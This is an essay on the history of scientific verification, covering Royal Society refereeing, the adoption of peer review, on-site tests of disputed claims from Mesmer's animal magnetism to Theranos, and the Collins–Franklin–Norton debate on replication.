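The Society's referees also rejected some good papers. In 1845 they turned down one by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases. The paper stayed in the archive until Lord Rayleigh, then secretary, had it printed in 1892. He blamed caution, writing that a learned society hesitates to publish "matter of uncertain value", so an unknown author with a highly speculative idea might do better elsewhere. A referee guarding a reputation has good reason to avoid risky papers,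 even though some of them will be right.

### Prestige and printing bills

The launch of the *Proceedings* changed what it meant to appear in the *Transactions*. Because the *Proceedings* summarised the papers read at meetings, the *Transactions* no longer had to represent them. By the 1850s the *Transactions* accepted only about 30% of submissions. Its papers were long, well illustrated and expensive, and the Society reserved refereeing for them. From 1840 a Fellow who had published in the *Transactions* could buy life membership for £40 instead of £60, but Fellows got no discount for publishing in the *Proceedings*.

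By 1894 the cost of printing had become alarming. The treasurer, John Evans, asked the Council for limits, and it set them at 40 pages and £35 of illustrations per paper, with exceptions. In a guidance letter that December, the Society asked referees whether a paper could be shortened, whether any parts were unnecessary, and whether the author could manage with fewer illustrations, "with a view to economy". From 1907 it also told referees what each paper would probably cost. Referees still seem to have been bad at saving money, since the *Transactions* carried 112 pages on the glands of marsupials in 1916.

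The guidance letter also said that a paper for the *Transactions* should "mark a distinct step in the advancement of Natural Knowledge". A referee who disbelieved a result could reject it as no advance, so truth mattered indirectly, as part of deciding whether the work deserved the space.

*Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2019) reports what happened to 6,665 manuscripts from that period. The Royal Society published about 12% in the *Transactions* and 78% in the *Proceedings*, and left only 10% unpublished. In the nineteenth century, most papers in the *Proceedings* had no referee. Using one became normal between about 1900 and 1930.

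A process that accepts nine papers in ten can't add much to a reader's confidence. Suppose half of the manuscripts were wrong and the Society never rejected a correct one. It would still have printed four out of every five wrong papers, and knowing that a paper had been accepted would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that it was right from 50% to only about 56%. The calculation leaves out the bad papers that the Fellows who communicated manuscripts had presumably stopped before this stage. But the Fellows also let through a growing number of papers by people outside the Society, and Evans worried that they weren't checking them carefully enough.

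### What became of the witnesses

The rules of 1752 required every paper to be read at a meeting before the Committee could consider it. By the second half of the nineteenth century there were too many papers for this, and the Fellows often heard only a title or an abstract. In February 1892, according to the University of St Andrews' *Was every paper read at the Society's weekly meetings?*, the Council formally accepted that reading the title was enough. Four years later the president, Joseph Lister, allowed only a selection of papers to be read at meetings, to leave time for discussion. Submissions kept rising, and were about four times as high in 1935 as in 1865. The share of papers from authors who were not Fellows rose from barely 40% in the 1860s to over 60% by the early twentieth century.

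Refereeing could also include the many Fellows who lived too far from London to attend weekly meetings, because manuscripts could be sent to them by post. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was one of the Society's busiest referees in the 1860s and 1870s while living in Glasgow.

Journals also became more important over the same period. Baldwin writes that in about 1800 it was acceptable to announce a result in a lecture, pamphlet, book or newspaper, but by 1900 a researcher had to publish in a reputable journal to get the credit. *350 years of scientific periodicals* (Fyfe, McDougall-Waters and Moxham, 2015) quotes Thomas Henry Huxley's 1866 claim that if every book except the *Philosophical Transactions* were destroyed, the foundations of physical science would survive. Researchers still often presented results publicly for the first time at meetings, months before the results appeared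 in print. *Making public ahead of print* (Fyfe and Moxham, 2016) describes the formal and informal discussion that grew up around these meetings.

These pressures explain why the Society stopped dealing with papers mainly at its meetings. It is reasonable to infer that they also ended the use of witnessed trials to establish results. Fellows cannot usefully watch an experiment that few of them understand, and a successful trial in London does little to convince a reader in Berlin who has never heard of the witnesses.

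In 1752 the Society's committee voted on abstracts of papers that someone had read aloud, and the rules required neither a witnessed trial nor a referee. The Society did not make written reports compulsory until eighty years later, so the dates do not fit a simple replacement of witnesses by referees. The Society told its readers to rely on the author throughout those eighty years and for another 125 years after it had referees.

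A referee is more like Boyle's distant readers than like the people who stood round the air pump, except that the referee knows more about the subject and can keep the description out of print.

### Journals without referees

In the early twentieth century some scientists thought refereeing was dying out. Henry Armstrong, a chemist on the Royal Society's Council, called it "an anachronism" in 1902 and wanted to appoint an editor instead. In 1922 a trade union for scientists complained that the Society's referees were "anonymous and irresponsible". Refereeing was also unpopular with authors because of the delay and with referees because of the work.

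Elsewhere, editors mostly did not use referees. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* were commercial journals that had to come out on time, so their editors went looking for papers and were reluctant to wait for outside opinions. The *British Medical Journal*, which used referees from 1870, was an exception. In Germany, powerful editors ran the leading journals. Max Planck was on the board of the *Annalen der Physik* for many years, and few physicists would have doubted that he could recognise a good paper. Baldwin concludes that using referees was a practical choice, and that journals lost no standing by doing without them.

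Albert Einstein's quarrel with *Physical Review* in 1936 shows how differently people saw refereeing. Early that summer he and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the journal a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Six weeks later the editor, John Tate, sent back a critical report and asked for a reply. Physics Today's *In referees we trust?* (2017), also by Baldwin, quotes Einstein's answer that he "had not authorized you to show it to specialists before it is printed". He withdrew the paper and never submitted another research article to the journal.

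Einstein had reason to be surprised. Tate had not used a referee for Einstein's previous submission, the paper with Boris Podolsky and Rosen that challenged quantum mechanics. *Physical Review* did not referee every paper as a matter of policy until the 1960s. Editors at American society journals in this period often accepted papers they liked on their own authority and used referees when they wanted help justifying a rejection. The reports could be casual, and Howard Robertson, a frequent referee for *Physical Review*, once wrote that a paper would be better in invisible ink.

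The 1936 referee was right to be critical, since gravitational waves do exist. Einstein and Rosen later published a revised version. Refereeing comes closest to testing whether a claim is true when the paper is theoretical, because the whole argument is on the page and an expert reader can catch a mistake in it.

Even where refereeing was routine, it could be very light. *Nature* has written about a batch of 1,600 Royal Society referee reports from 1949 to 1954. Horizons' *Publishing rubbish* describes one of them, Dorothy Hodgkin's 1953 report on a manuscript in which Francis Crick and James Watson described the structure of DNA, which is about 50 words long.

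### Public money and a new name

After the Second World War there were many more scientists, and editors could no longer keep up with the papers they received. The editorial board of the American weekly *Science* had done its own refereeing, but in the 1950s its members complained that judging hundreds of technical papers was neither pleasant nor a good use of their time, and they began sending papers to outside referees. Alexander Gutman founded the *American Journal of Medicine* in 1946 intending to make almost all the decisions himself, but by the 1960s he too was asking for outside opinions.

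Editors wanted referees because they were overworked, but that doesn't explain why scientists came to see refereeing as part of what makes work scientific. In 2015 Fyfe wrote that historians did not yet know enough to say why. Baldwin has since proposed an explanation based on public money and who should control it.

By 1953 US federal spending on science had grown by a factor of 25, counting from before the war in Baldwin's Physics Today article and from 1948 in her later one. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which the government set up in 1950 to fund research, asked outside experts for opinions on proposals, but its staff made the decisions. In the early 1970s the American economy was in trouble and Congress was looking for savings. Senator William Proxmire started his Golden Fleece Award for wasteful spending in March 1975 and gave the first two to NSF projects, one on why people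 are attracted to each other and one on why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress.

Representative John Conlan attacked the review process itself. He objected to a school social-science course that the NSF had paid for, and asked how it had been approved. He claimed that staff could do as they liked and often ignored the reviewers, and he demanded the full reports with the reviewers' names. The director, Guyford Stever, refused, saying that reviewers had written in confidence. Conlan's complaint about access was much like Hobbes's against the Royal Society, but Conlan sat on the committee that oversaw the NSF.

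A House subcommittee held six days of hearings in July 1975. Stever, the NSF's director, promised that from January 1976 applicants would see complete copies of the reviewers' reports on their proposals, but he insisted that the reviewers stay anonymous. The NSF would also set up an audit office to ensure its staff gave proper weight to reviewers' opinions. Nearly all the witnesses defended review by fellow scientists, and one called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". Although the review process had come under attack, the changes left scientists in control of the judgements and gave reviewers more power, while making the NSF more accountable to Congress.

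The witnesses were defending a way of awarding grants. A grant proposal describes work not yet done, so there is no result to witness, repeat or audit. An expert can judge whether the plan is sensible and the applicant competent, and there may be no better way to choose. But judging a finished experiment is a different task, so a good record of choosing proposals would not show that reviewers can tell whether an experiment is sound.

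The name "peer review" made it easier to treat the two as the same. It came into use in the 1960s and early 1970s, first for doctors assessing other doctors and for the panels that judged grants at the National Institutes of Health. In 1973 the physician Irvine Page listed the term's meanings in a medical journal. He included both of these and the British House of Lords examining its own members, but not the refereeing of papers. Journals adopted the term over the following years. Baldwin points out that it also implies the judge must be a fellow expert, which "referee" does not.

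### How late the new meaning came

Baldwin dates the link between peer review and scientific legitimacy to the United States in the 1970s. British evidence suggests that a similar link existed a little earlier. In 1957, the last year of the disclaimer, the Royal Society's assistant secretary told a meeting of librarians that "high-class refereeing" kept up the quality of what learned societies published. Ten years later the Society rejected a proposal to print unrefereed papers because standards might fall. In 1968 the physicist John Ziman described refereeing as "the imprimatur of scientific authenticity". The hearings probably strengthened and spread a view that some scientists already held.

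*Peer review* (Harvard's Department of the History of Science, 2016) summarises the historian Alex Csiszar's argument that the turning points in the history of refereeing came when the public status of science was being renegotiated. This pattern fits the 1830s and the 1970s well. It also fits 1752, when the Royal Society changed its procedures because a satirist had made it look ridiculous.

Much of this history comes from one society's archive. A letter in Physics Today fairly objected that historians should look beyond Britain before calling Whewell the inventor of peer review, and research on other countries might turn up earlier referees. It would be less likely to show that referees replaced demonstration as the test of truth, because what is known about France and Germany suggests otherwise. The French tested claims by experiment and then stopped, and leading German journals relied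 on their editors.

Refereeing eventually took over one function of witnesses, giving strangers a reason to believe a report. Boyle had given his readers the names of his witnesses, while readers in the 1980s often treated the name of a refereed journal as reason enough. But this reliance developed long after the early witnessed trials, and societies had built the procedure to share out blame, space and prestige. Hardly anyone had yet measured how well referees could tell good work from bad.

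Some editors who adopted refereeing late did so for reasons other than a belief that it found the truth. David Davies made it standard at *Nature* when he became editor in 1973, partly to answer charges of cronyism. *The Lancet* held out longer. In 1989 its editors wrote that "in the United States far too much is being asked of peer review", and assured readers that their own reviewers were advisers who did not make the decisions. The journal still used more and more reviewers because its editors feared losing American authors and readers.

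## Disputed results tested on the spot, 1784–2016

Both before and after journals adopted refereeing, scientists who could not believe a published result sometimes went to the laboratory to see it for themselves. Some of these visits exposed errors that dozens of papers had missed, but a visitor can also be convinced by a staged demonstration. Whether a visit exposes an error or misleads the visitor depends mostly on who controls the conditions and who knows what result to expect.

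### Animal magnetism

Franz Mesmer, a physician who moved to Paris in 1778, taught that an invisible fluid fills the universe and that disturbances in its flow through the body cause every disease. He claimed to correct the flow with his hands or an iron rod, and called this animal magnetism. At the public treatments, patients sat in rows around a covered oak tub with iron rods sticking out, while someone played the piano in a corner. Some patients coughed or felt warm, and others had convulsions, known as crises, with piercing cries and tears. Many Parisians had heard of astonishing cures.

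In 1784 the French government appointed a commission that included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Mesmer would let outsiders judge his results but not his methods, so the commissioners worked with his follower Deslon. Donaldson (2014), in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, translates their report and Lavoisier's plan for the experiments.

Deslon wanted the commissioners to study cures. They declined because many patients recover without treatment, and people would credit magnetism with those recoveries even if it did not exist. A fair comparison could have avoided this problem. Mesmer had proposed one to the Paris Faculty of Medicine in 1780, with twenty-four patients divided by lot between his treatment and the ordinary one, but the Faculty refused.

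The commissioners had seen the convulsions and accepted that they were real. Watching more of them could not reveal the cause, because everyone at the tub both received the supposed fluid and knew they were receiving it. Lavoisier proposed to test the effects of the fluid and the belief separately. The commissioners would magnetise some people without their knowledge and persuade others that they were being magnetised when they were not.

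For one trial, in the garden of Franklin's house at Passy, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree. In theory, a sensitive person who stood under it would have a crisis, and Deslon had agreed beforehand that the experiment must work with such a person. He brought the subject himself, a boy of about twelve. The commissioners kept the boy indoors until the tree was ready, then blindfolded him and stood between him and Deslon to prevent signals. They had him embrace four unmagnetised trees for two minutes each. He sweated and coughed at the first, about 27 feet from the magnetised tree, and felt worse at the second and third. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went rigid.

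Deslon explained afterwards that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his presence had strengthened them. The commissioners replied that in that case a person sensitive to magnetism could not safely walk into a garden.

The boy's collapse showed that belief could produce a crisis without magnetism. The commissioners also tested whether magnetism could produce one without belief. Their subject was a linen worker who had convulsed within three minutes at Passy when she wrongly thought Deslon was magnetising her through a door. They replaced the door between two rooms with a paper screen and seated her beside it. A doctor on the other side magnetised her from a foot and a half away for half an hour, while she chatted cheerfully. He then came round and repeated the treatment in front of her, with the magnetic poles deliberately wrong. By Deslon's theory this should have had no effect, but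 she was in full convulsions within twelve minutes.

In the tree trial, the boy's symptoms grew from one tree to the next, so if the magnetised tree had come fourth, the trial would have seemed to show that magnetism worked. A series of trials with the order chosen by lot would have been better. The commissioners also knew throughout what they were doing to their subjects, and they sometimes asked leading questions on purpose. Neither problem probably did much harm to the trial with the paper screen, because an observer is unlikely to overlook or imagine a convulsion.

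### N-rays

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, which he named N-rays after his university town, Nancy. He detected them in a darkened room by a slight brightening of a spark, flame or patch of phosphorescent paint, a change that an observer can easily imagine. Almost everything seemed to give off N-rays except green wood and certain treated metals. According to Tes' *Historic Blunders*, dozens of other scientists repeated his experiments, including Jean Becquerel. Blondlot also offered photographs as evidence.

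Outside France, Lord Kelvin and several other leading physicists could not detect the rays. This did not settle the dispute, because believers could always blame a failure on poor equipment or untrained eyes. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* reports that some of these physicists decided at the 1904 meeting of the British Association that one of them should visit Blondlot. They chose Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, an expert in optics who had exposed fraudulent spiritualists.

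Lead was thought to block the rays, and Wood offered to put a lead screen in their path and then remove it. In a popular retelling by Huxley, Blondlot confidently said when the screen was there and when it was not, though Wood never moved it. Blondlot also used a prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, in which Wood could see nothing. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked him to repeat the observation. Blondlot still reported the same pattern, according to APS's *September 1904*.

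In a letter to *Nature* that September, Wood also discussed the photographs. The operator had moved the plate by hand between exposures with and without the rays, and he knew which was which. He could have unintentionally exposed one set slightly longer.

Wood's trick worked because only he knew the state of the apparatus. Blondlot's supporters had mostly been looking for a faint change while knowing when it should appear, so dozens of them could make the same mistake. Wood tested only one laboratory, but it was the one where the effect was supposed to be clearest. Most scientists lost interest in N-rays after his letter.

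### High dilutions

*Nature* had published Wood's exposure of N-rays after other journals had published the claims. In 1988 it published both a new disputed claim and, four weeks later, its exposure. Jacques Benveniste, an immunologist at the French medical research institute INSERM, studied basophils, which are white blood cells that release granules when exposed to a certain antibody. He and his colleagues reported that the cells still reacted to solutions so dilute that no antibody should have been left, a result that, if right, supported homeopathy. A tube that starts with a billion billion molecules has about one left after eighteen tenfold dilutions, and Benveniste's group made as many as 120.

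According to The Skeptic's *Is there antibody there?*, the editors of *Nature* agreed to publish only if other laboratories confirmed Benveniste's result and he let a team the editors chose watch the experiment. Laboratories in several countries obtained the same result. So the claim had already been reviewed and replicated when the paper appeared on 30 June 1988.

The journal's editor, John Maddox, then visited Benveniste's laboratory with Walter Stewart, a chemist who investigated scientific misconduct, and the magician James Randi. According to Omni (1989), they saw seven runs of the experiment and examined five years of laboratory records. The effect appeared in four runs but not in the other three, which were the only double-blind ones. In those three, the team had coded the tubes twice at random so that the person counting the cells could not tell which held antibody. If blinding made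 no difference and the three failures were distributed at random among the seven runs, they would match the three blinded runs one time in 35.

Benveniste objected that none of his visitors had any experience in immunology. He accused them of terrorising his staff and creating a "tornado" of suspicion and pressure, and he advised other scientists never to let such people in.

The first objection is weak, since coding tubes takes no knowledge of immunology and Benveniste's own staff did the counting. The second is stronger. The blinded runs came last, when the staff may have been under the most strain, so blinding was not the only thing that had changed. However, the visitors were also there for the open runs that succeeded. Three failures were still little evidence for calling years of work a delusion, as the team did. Benveniste later claimed, in an account published by The Anomalist, that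 ten researchers had confirmed the effect in other biological systems, often in blind experiments.

Garfield (1988), in *Contrary to Nature?*, wrote that many scientists could not understand why *Nature* had handled the affair as it did. Maddox could have insisted on the visit before publication, when a failed test would have kept the paper out of print.

Shneour (1989) pointed out in *The Benveniste Case* that the team's report avoided suggesting fraud. Blinding made the question of fraud less urgent, because someone who doesn't know which tubes hold antibody cannot favour them, whether from hope or dishonesty.

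### Cold fusion

A visiting sceptic can test an effect by coding tubes or removing a prism only if the claimant can produce the effect when asked. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. A palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium, and they measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Many laboratories were already trying to repeat the work from news reports when the pair's short paper came out in an electrochemistry journal in April. Fleischmann and Pons soon had to correct the paper.

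Most laboratories that tried to repeat Pons and Fleischmann's cold fusion experiment found nothing, and within months most physicists had rejected the claim. Michael Salamon, a physicist at Pons's university, Utah, placed detectors beside Pons's own cells for about five weeks and found none of the radiation that fusion should give off. A US Department of Energy panel visited several laboratories and reported in November 1989 that the evidence for a useful source of energy was not convincing. It opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments.

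Supporters could still say that the failed attempts had used the wrong conditions. Matthew Trevithick of Google thought this was possible, and in 2015 the company began paying for a new attempt. According to *Physics World*, Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers, who kept the work quiet for four years. Their paper in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect.

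Google's team did not rule cold fusion out. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* gives one reason. Experimenters at the research institute SRI International detected excess heat in the 1990s, but only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Curtis Berlinguette, the chemist who led the Google team, says it is hard to hold the metal in that state long enough for reliable measurements.

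This makes the surviving claim hard to test. A sceptic could quickly refute a claim that a certain procedure always makes the cell give off heat. But nobody can refute a claim about conditions that nobody can maintain, which is a reason to give it little credence. Studying the metal itself is still reasonable. Ball considers a later *Nature* paper a vindication of the team, which argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if this kind of fusion proved impossible.

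### A false signal at LIGO

Failing to find an effect is evidence against it only if the experiment could have detected it. Physicists looking for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding stars send out, tested their own ability to detect them. Harry Collins had used earlier disputed claims in their field to develop his idea of the experimenter's regress. By 2010 the physicists were searching with the two LIGO detectors in the United States and Virgo in Italy, and nobody had yet detected a wave directly.

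The analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add one or more false signals to the data, or none. The answer would stay in a sealed envelope until the search was over. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors and a weaker one in Virgo. According to LIGO's account, hundreds of scientists examined it over the following months. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, which made the chance of one during that run of about fifteen months roughly one in 5,000. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish.

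On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video, a colleague opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was false. The analysts had described two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but their colleagues had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star elsewhere in the sky. Those colleagues had used old software with an outdated model and a sign error affecting one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right answers.

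The exercise showed that the group could find and accurately describe a signal of a kind it was looking for. It did not show how often they would miss one, which they tested with many other simulated signals, or whether they would recognise something nobody had predicted. The sealed envelope also protected them from wishful thinking. A member praised the scheme in slides for a talk (LIGO, 2017) because it gave everyone a reason to doubt, whatever they already believed.

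That doubt remained when a real signal arrived on 14 September 2015. LIGO's *New Territory* describes how its author at first concluded that colleagues had inserted the signal without telling the rest of the collaboration. The collaboration had to check that nobody had done so.

### Theranos

LIGO's analysts risked failing in front of 400 colleagues, but a failure would have been much harder to notice in the demonstrations that visitors saw at Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that its machines could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company had a distinguished board and a contract with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which opened its first Theranos centre in September 2013. Theranos kept the details of its technology secret.

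When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Holmes and Theranos's chief operating officer, Ramesh Balwani, with fraud in 2018, it described the demonstrations. Potential investors gave blood from a finger and saw someone put the sample into a Theranos device or take it away for analysis. Press Herald reports that the SEC also alleged that Holmes led executives of a pharmacy company past a room full of "miniLab" analysers that could not do clinical tests. The SEC said that Theranos never used the miniLab for patients' tests in its clinical laboratory. According to BioPharma Dive, Theranos's technology performed only 12 of the 200 tests on its menu, and other companies' machines did the rest.

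These visitors saw a finger-prick, a machine and perhaps a printed result. They would have seen the same if an ordinary analyser in another room had tested the blood, so the demonstration was hardly evidence that the machine worked.

American clinical laboratories already face a better test, in which an outside agency sends them samples three times a year and keeps the correct values to itself (McGinn, 2022, *Startup Ethics*). The laboratory has to analyse these samples with its usual equipment, because good results from a different machine would not show whether the one it uses on patients is accurate. Theranos also had to validate each test before using it. In one internal experiment, its Edison device, an earlier machine than the miniLab, detected 65% of syphilis-positive samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's validation report put the figure at 95%.

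The first independent comparison of Theranos's blood tests with those of other laboratories was published in 2016. For *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues recruited 60 people in Phoenix, Arizona, in July 2015. Each gave blood four times within six and a half hours, twice from a finger at Theranos outlets and twice from a vein for the large laboratories Quest and LabCorp. The researchers compared 22 measurements without considering how each company obtained them. Theranos reported 12.2% of its results as outside the normal range, against 7.5% for Quest and 8.3% for LabCorp. It also failed to return 2.2% of measurements, while the other two returned nearly all of theirs. Its cholesterol results differed from theirs, but most of its other results agreed.

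This was a much fairer test than the company's own demonstrations, and it found a real problem. But it could not show which machines Theranos used; that had to come from people with access to the laboratory. Theranos ran many tests on other companies' equipment, so broad agreement with other laboratories did not prove that its own invention worked. A former employee complained to the federal regulator in September 2015, and inspectors made a surprise visit that month. Theranos later voided tens of thousands of results, and in July 2016 the regulator barred it from running a clinical laboratory. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

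### What makes a demonstration a test

| Case | Who set the conditions | Who lacked the answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal magnetism, 1784 | Commissioners, with Deslon's agreement | The patients | Crises followed belief |
| N-rays, 1904 | Wood, in secret | Blondlot | He reported the pattern without the prism |
| High dilutions, 1988 | *Nature*'s team | Staff counting cells | The effect vanished in blinded runs |
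| Cold fusion, 1989–2019 | Each laboratory | Usually nobody | No effect that others could reliably produce |
| LIGO, 2010 | A few members, in secret | The analysts | They found the hidden signal |
| Theranos's shows | Theranos | The audience | The device appeared to work |
| Theranos comparison, 2015 | Outside researchers | Everyone, since nobody knew the true values | Mostly agreed, but not on cholesterol |

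In the tests of 1784, 1904, 1988 and 2010, the people whose reactions or judgements produced the result did not know what it ought to be. At Theranos's demonstrations, the company knew how the device performed and the audience did not, which is the wrong way round. Boyle's witnesses also saw only the trial that the operator had prepared.

It also helps if the claimant accepts the conditions in advance. Deslon had said that the tree experiment must work with a sensitive subject, so his later explanation about naturally magnetic trees sounded like an excuse. Benveniste had agreed to a visit, but he could still dispute how his visitors had conducted it. Everyone present must also be able to recognise a failure. When the boy fell unconscious under the wrong tree, the failure was hard to explain away, but an investor cannot check a test if the sample is taken into another room.

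A blind test can be strong evidence for a claim as well as against it. Suppose Blondlot had said correctly, ten times running, whether a hidden lead screen was in place, with a coin toss deciding each time. Someone guessing would manage this about once in 1,000 attempts. If real N-rays would always have let him answer correctly, ten correct answers would turn odds of 1 to 100 that N-rays exist into about 10 to 1 in their favour. The calculation assumes that Blondlot had no other way of learning whether the screen was there, such as a sound or a signal from an assistant. People skilled in deception are good at spotting such cues, which is a reason to take a magician to the laboratory.

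## What a repeated experiment proves: the debate since 1934

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". If an effect happens regularly under stated conditions, anyone who doubts it can check it without trusting the discoverer. Repetition also helps to rule out coincidence. Popper applied the rule to refutations as well as discoveries. He thought physicists should abandon a theory when others can reproduce an effect that conflicts with it, but not because of a few stray observations.

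Popper required results to be repeatable but did not claim that every repeatable result is correct. Dozens of scientists reported N-rays, which do not exist. The requirement is too strict if it applies to single events, because nobody can repeat a supernova. Astronomers believe in a particular supernova because several telescopes recorded it and because other stars explode in much the same way. The bigger difficulty is that Popper assumed people can tell when they have repeated an experiment.

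### Lasers and gravitational waves

In the early 1970s Harry Collins interviewed British scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and published papers described it. None of the groups Collins studied got a laser working from written sources alone, just as Boyle's readers had trouble building his air pump from his written account. Every group that succeeded had dealt directly with someone who had already built the laser, and advice from go-betweens who had not built one didn't help. Collins concluded that the job took "tacit knowledge", meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down.

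At least the laser builders knew when they had failed. A good TEA laser could vaporise concrete, so nobody argued about whose laser worked.

Joseph Weber's experiment had no such test. Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, looked for gravitational waves with aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne, which a passing wave should set ringing very faintly. In 1969 he reported that bars in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres apart, had rung at the same moments. Several groups then built their own bars and found nothing. But none had copied Weber's equipment exactly, so anyone who disliked a result could blame a difference in the equipment. Collins began interviewing these physicists in 1972 and found that they disagreed about which detectors were any good.

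The experimenter's regress is the argument he drew from this. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates it briefly, and it can be set out in steps:

1. Scientists test a disputed effect by repeating the experiment.
2. A repetition counts only if they did it competently.
3. Experimenting takes tacit skill, so the only reliable sign of competence is that the experiment gives the right result.
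4. The right result is a detection if the effect exists and no detection if it does not.
5. Whether the effect exists is the question they are trying to answer.
6. So they cannot tell which experiments were competent until they have answered the question, and they cannot use the experiments to answer it until they know which were competent.

Collins argued that repeating Weber's experiment therefore could not settle the matter on its own. Negative results helped discredit Weber's claims, but so did certain scientists who worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

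### Franklin's reply

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin rejected the third step. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin 1999), a reply that first appeared in 1994, he argued that physicists have other ways to judge an apparatus and that Weber's critics used them.

To calibrate their equipment, the critics gave their bars small electrical pulses of known size and checked that the equipment registered them. Their method of analysing the data picked up these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves would have a different shape from the pulses, and that his method was better suited to real waves. So the critics reanalysed their own data with his method, and still found nothing.

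They also looked for mistakes in Weber's work. An error in one of his computer programs had produced false coincidences. Worse, he announced coincidences between his detector and another group's, but the two had recorded their times in different time zones. He had been comparing readings taken about four hours apart, so no wave could have caused the matches.

Collins replied that calibration with electrical pulses need not have ended the argument, because one could always dispute whether an electrical push resembles a gravitational wave. He thought Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the test. Other physicists had used gravity itself to shake the bars, by moving weights nearby. Weber could have objected to that too, by arguing that the pull of a nearby weight differs from a wave that has crossed space. Collins also denied holding two views that he thought Franklin attributed to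 him: that Weber's critics were irrational and that replication is impossible.

Collins is right that no calibration forces a determined opponent to give in, but each refusal commits the opponent to a new claim. Someone who says that a bar would respond to a wave but not to an equally strong push has to defend that claim about how bars work. The time-zone mistake did more damage, and it had nothing to do with calibration. Like Wood's trick with the prism, though by accident, it showed that Weber's procedure could find coincidences where there were none. His critics could establish this without knowing whether gravitational waves exist.

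The regress therefore holds in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the effect is faint, only one kind of instrument can detect it, and nobody can supply a known signal that both sides accept. Huygens's suspended water met these conditions for more than a year, but a TEA laser never did. Feiten notes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins himself chose the laser to illustrate the normal phase of science and gravitational waves to illustrate an extraordinary one.

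Perovic (2017) returned to the debate over calibration in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, this time for a much larger machine than Weber's bars. Gravitational waves no longer belong to the narrow set of cases. By Collins's count, about half a dozen further claims to have detected them before 2015 were fiercely disputed and then rejected. He was reading the scientists' emails when LIGO recorded its signal in September 2015, and within three days he had decided that it was "the real thing". As a sociologist he still thinks he should explain their agreement without mentioning whether the waves are real, since "because it is true" would cut every inquiry short. He accepts that physicists can now judge a detector by whether it finds waves. They also have evidence from a different kind of instrument, a satellite that recorded a burst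 of gamma rays in August 2017, about two seconds after LIGO and Virgo detected waves from two merging neutron stars.

### Norton's four cases

Collins asked how anyone knows that a repetition was a good one. In *Replicability of Experiment*, Norton (2015) argued that even when they do know, no general rule determines what follows. He objected to the obvious rule, that successful replication is a good sign that a result is genuine and failure a good sign that it is not, because nobody can say in general how good a sign it is or how many successes outweigh a failure. He also found cases in which scientists reasonably ignored a success or a failure.

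John Norton thinks that facts about the subject, rather than a universal logic, justify an inference from evidence. Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride from a single sample. Generalizing from one sample would be reckless with most things, but mineralogists already knew that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, so she didn't need to repeat the observation a hundred times.

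Norton says researchers need two kinds of background facts to interpret an experiment: how the effect would appear if it were real, and what else could have produced the result. Replication mostly helps with the second, by ruling out the original experimenter's habits and equipment as causes.

Stomach ulcers are his example of replication working as most people expect. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in stomach samples from patients with gastritis and ulcers. The *Lancet*'s editors wanted to print their fuller paper in 1984 but could not find a reviewer who believed it, because everyone thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. A colleague named Skirrow persuaded the editors by repeating the work in his own laboratory and reporting similar results, and they soon printed the paper unaltered. By 1987 researchers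 on several continents had also found the bacterium.

Norton argues that the US Department of Energy's panel on cold fusion relied more on nuclear physics than on failed replications. The panel listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not, a poor record but hardly bad enough to dismiss a possible new source of energy. Fusion on the scale claimed should have released a billion times more neutrons than Fleischmann and Pons reported. One physicist calculated that it would have released a trillion a second, enough to kill everyone in the room. Palladium also does not squeeze deuterium atoms together as the claim required. They come no closer than 0.17 nanometres in the metal, while the two atoms in a molecule of deuterium gas are 0.074 nanometres apart.

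Supporters of cold fusion also call replication the gold standard, and one of them published a table of reported successes nearly ten pages long. They concluded that existing nuclear theory must be wrong. Supporters and critics had much the same experimental record but disagreed about how far to trust nuclear physics.

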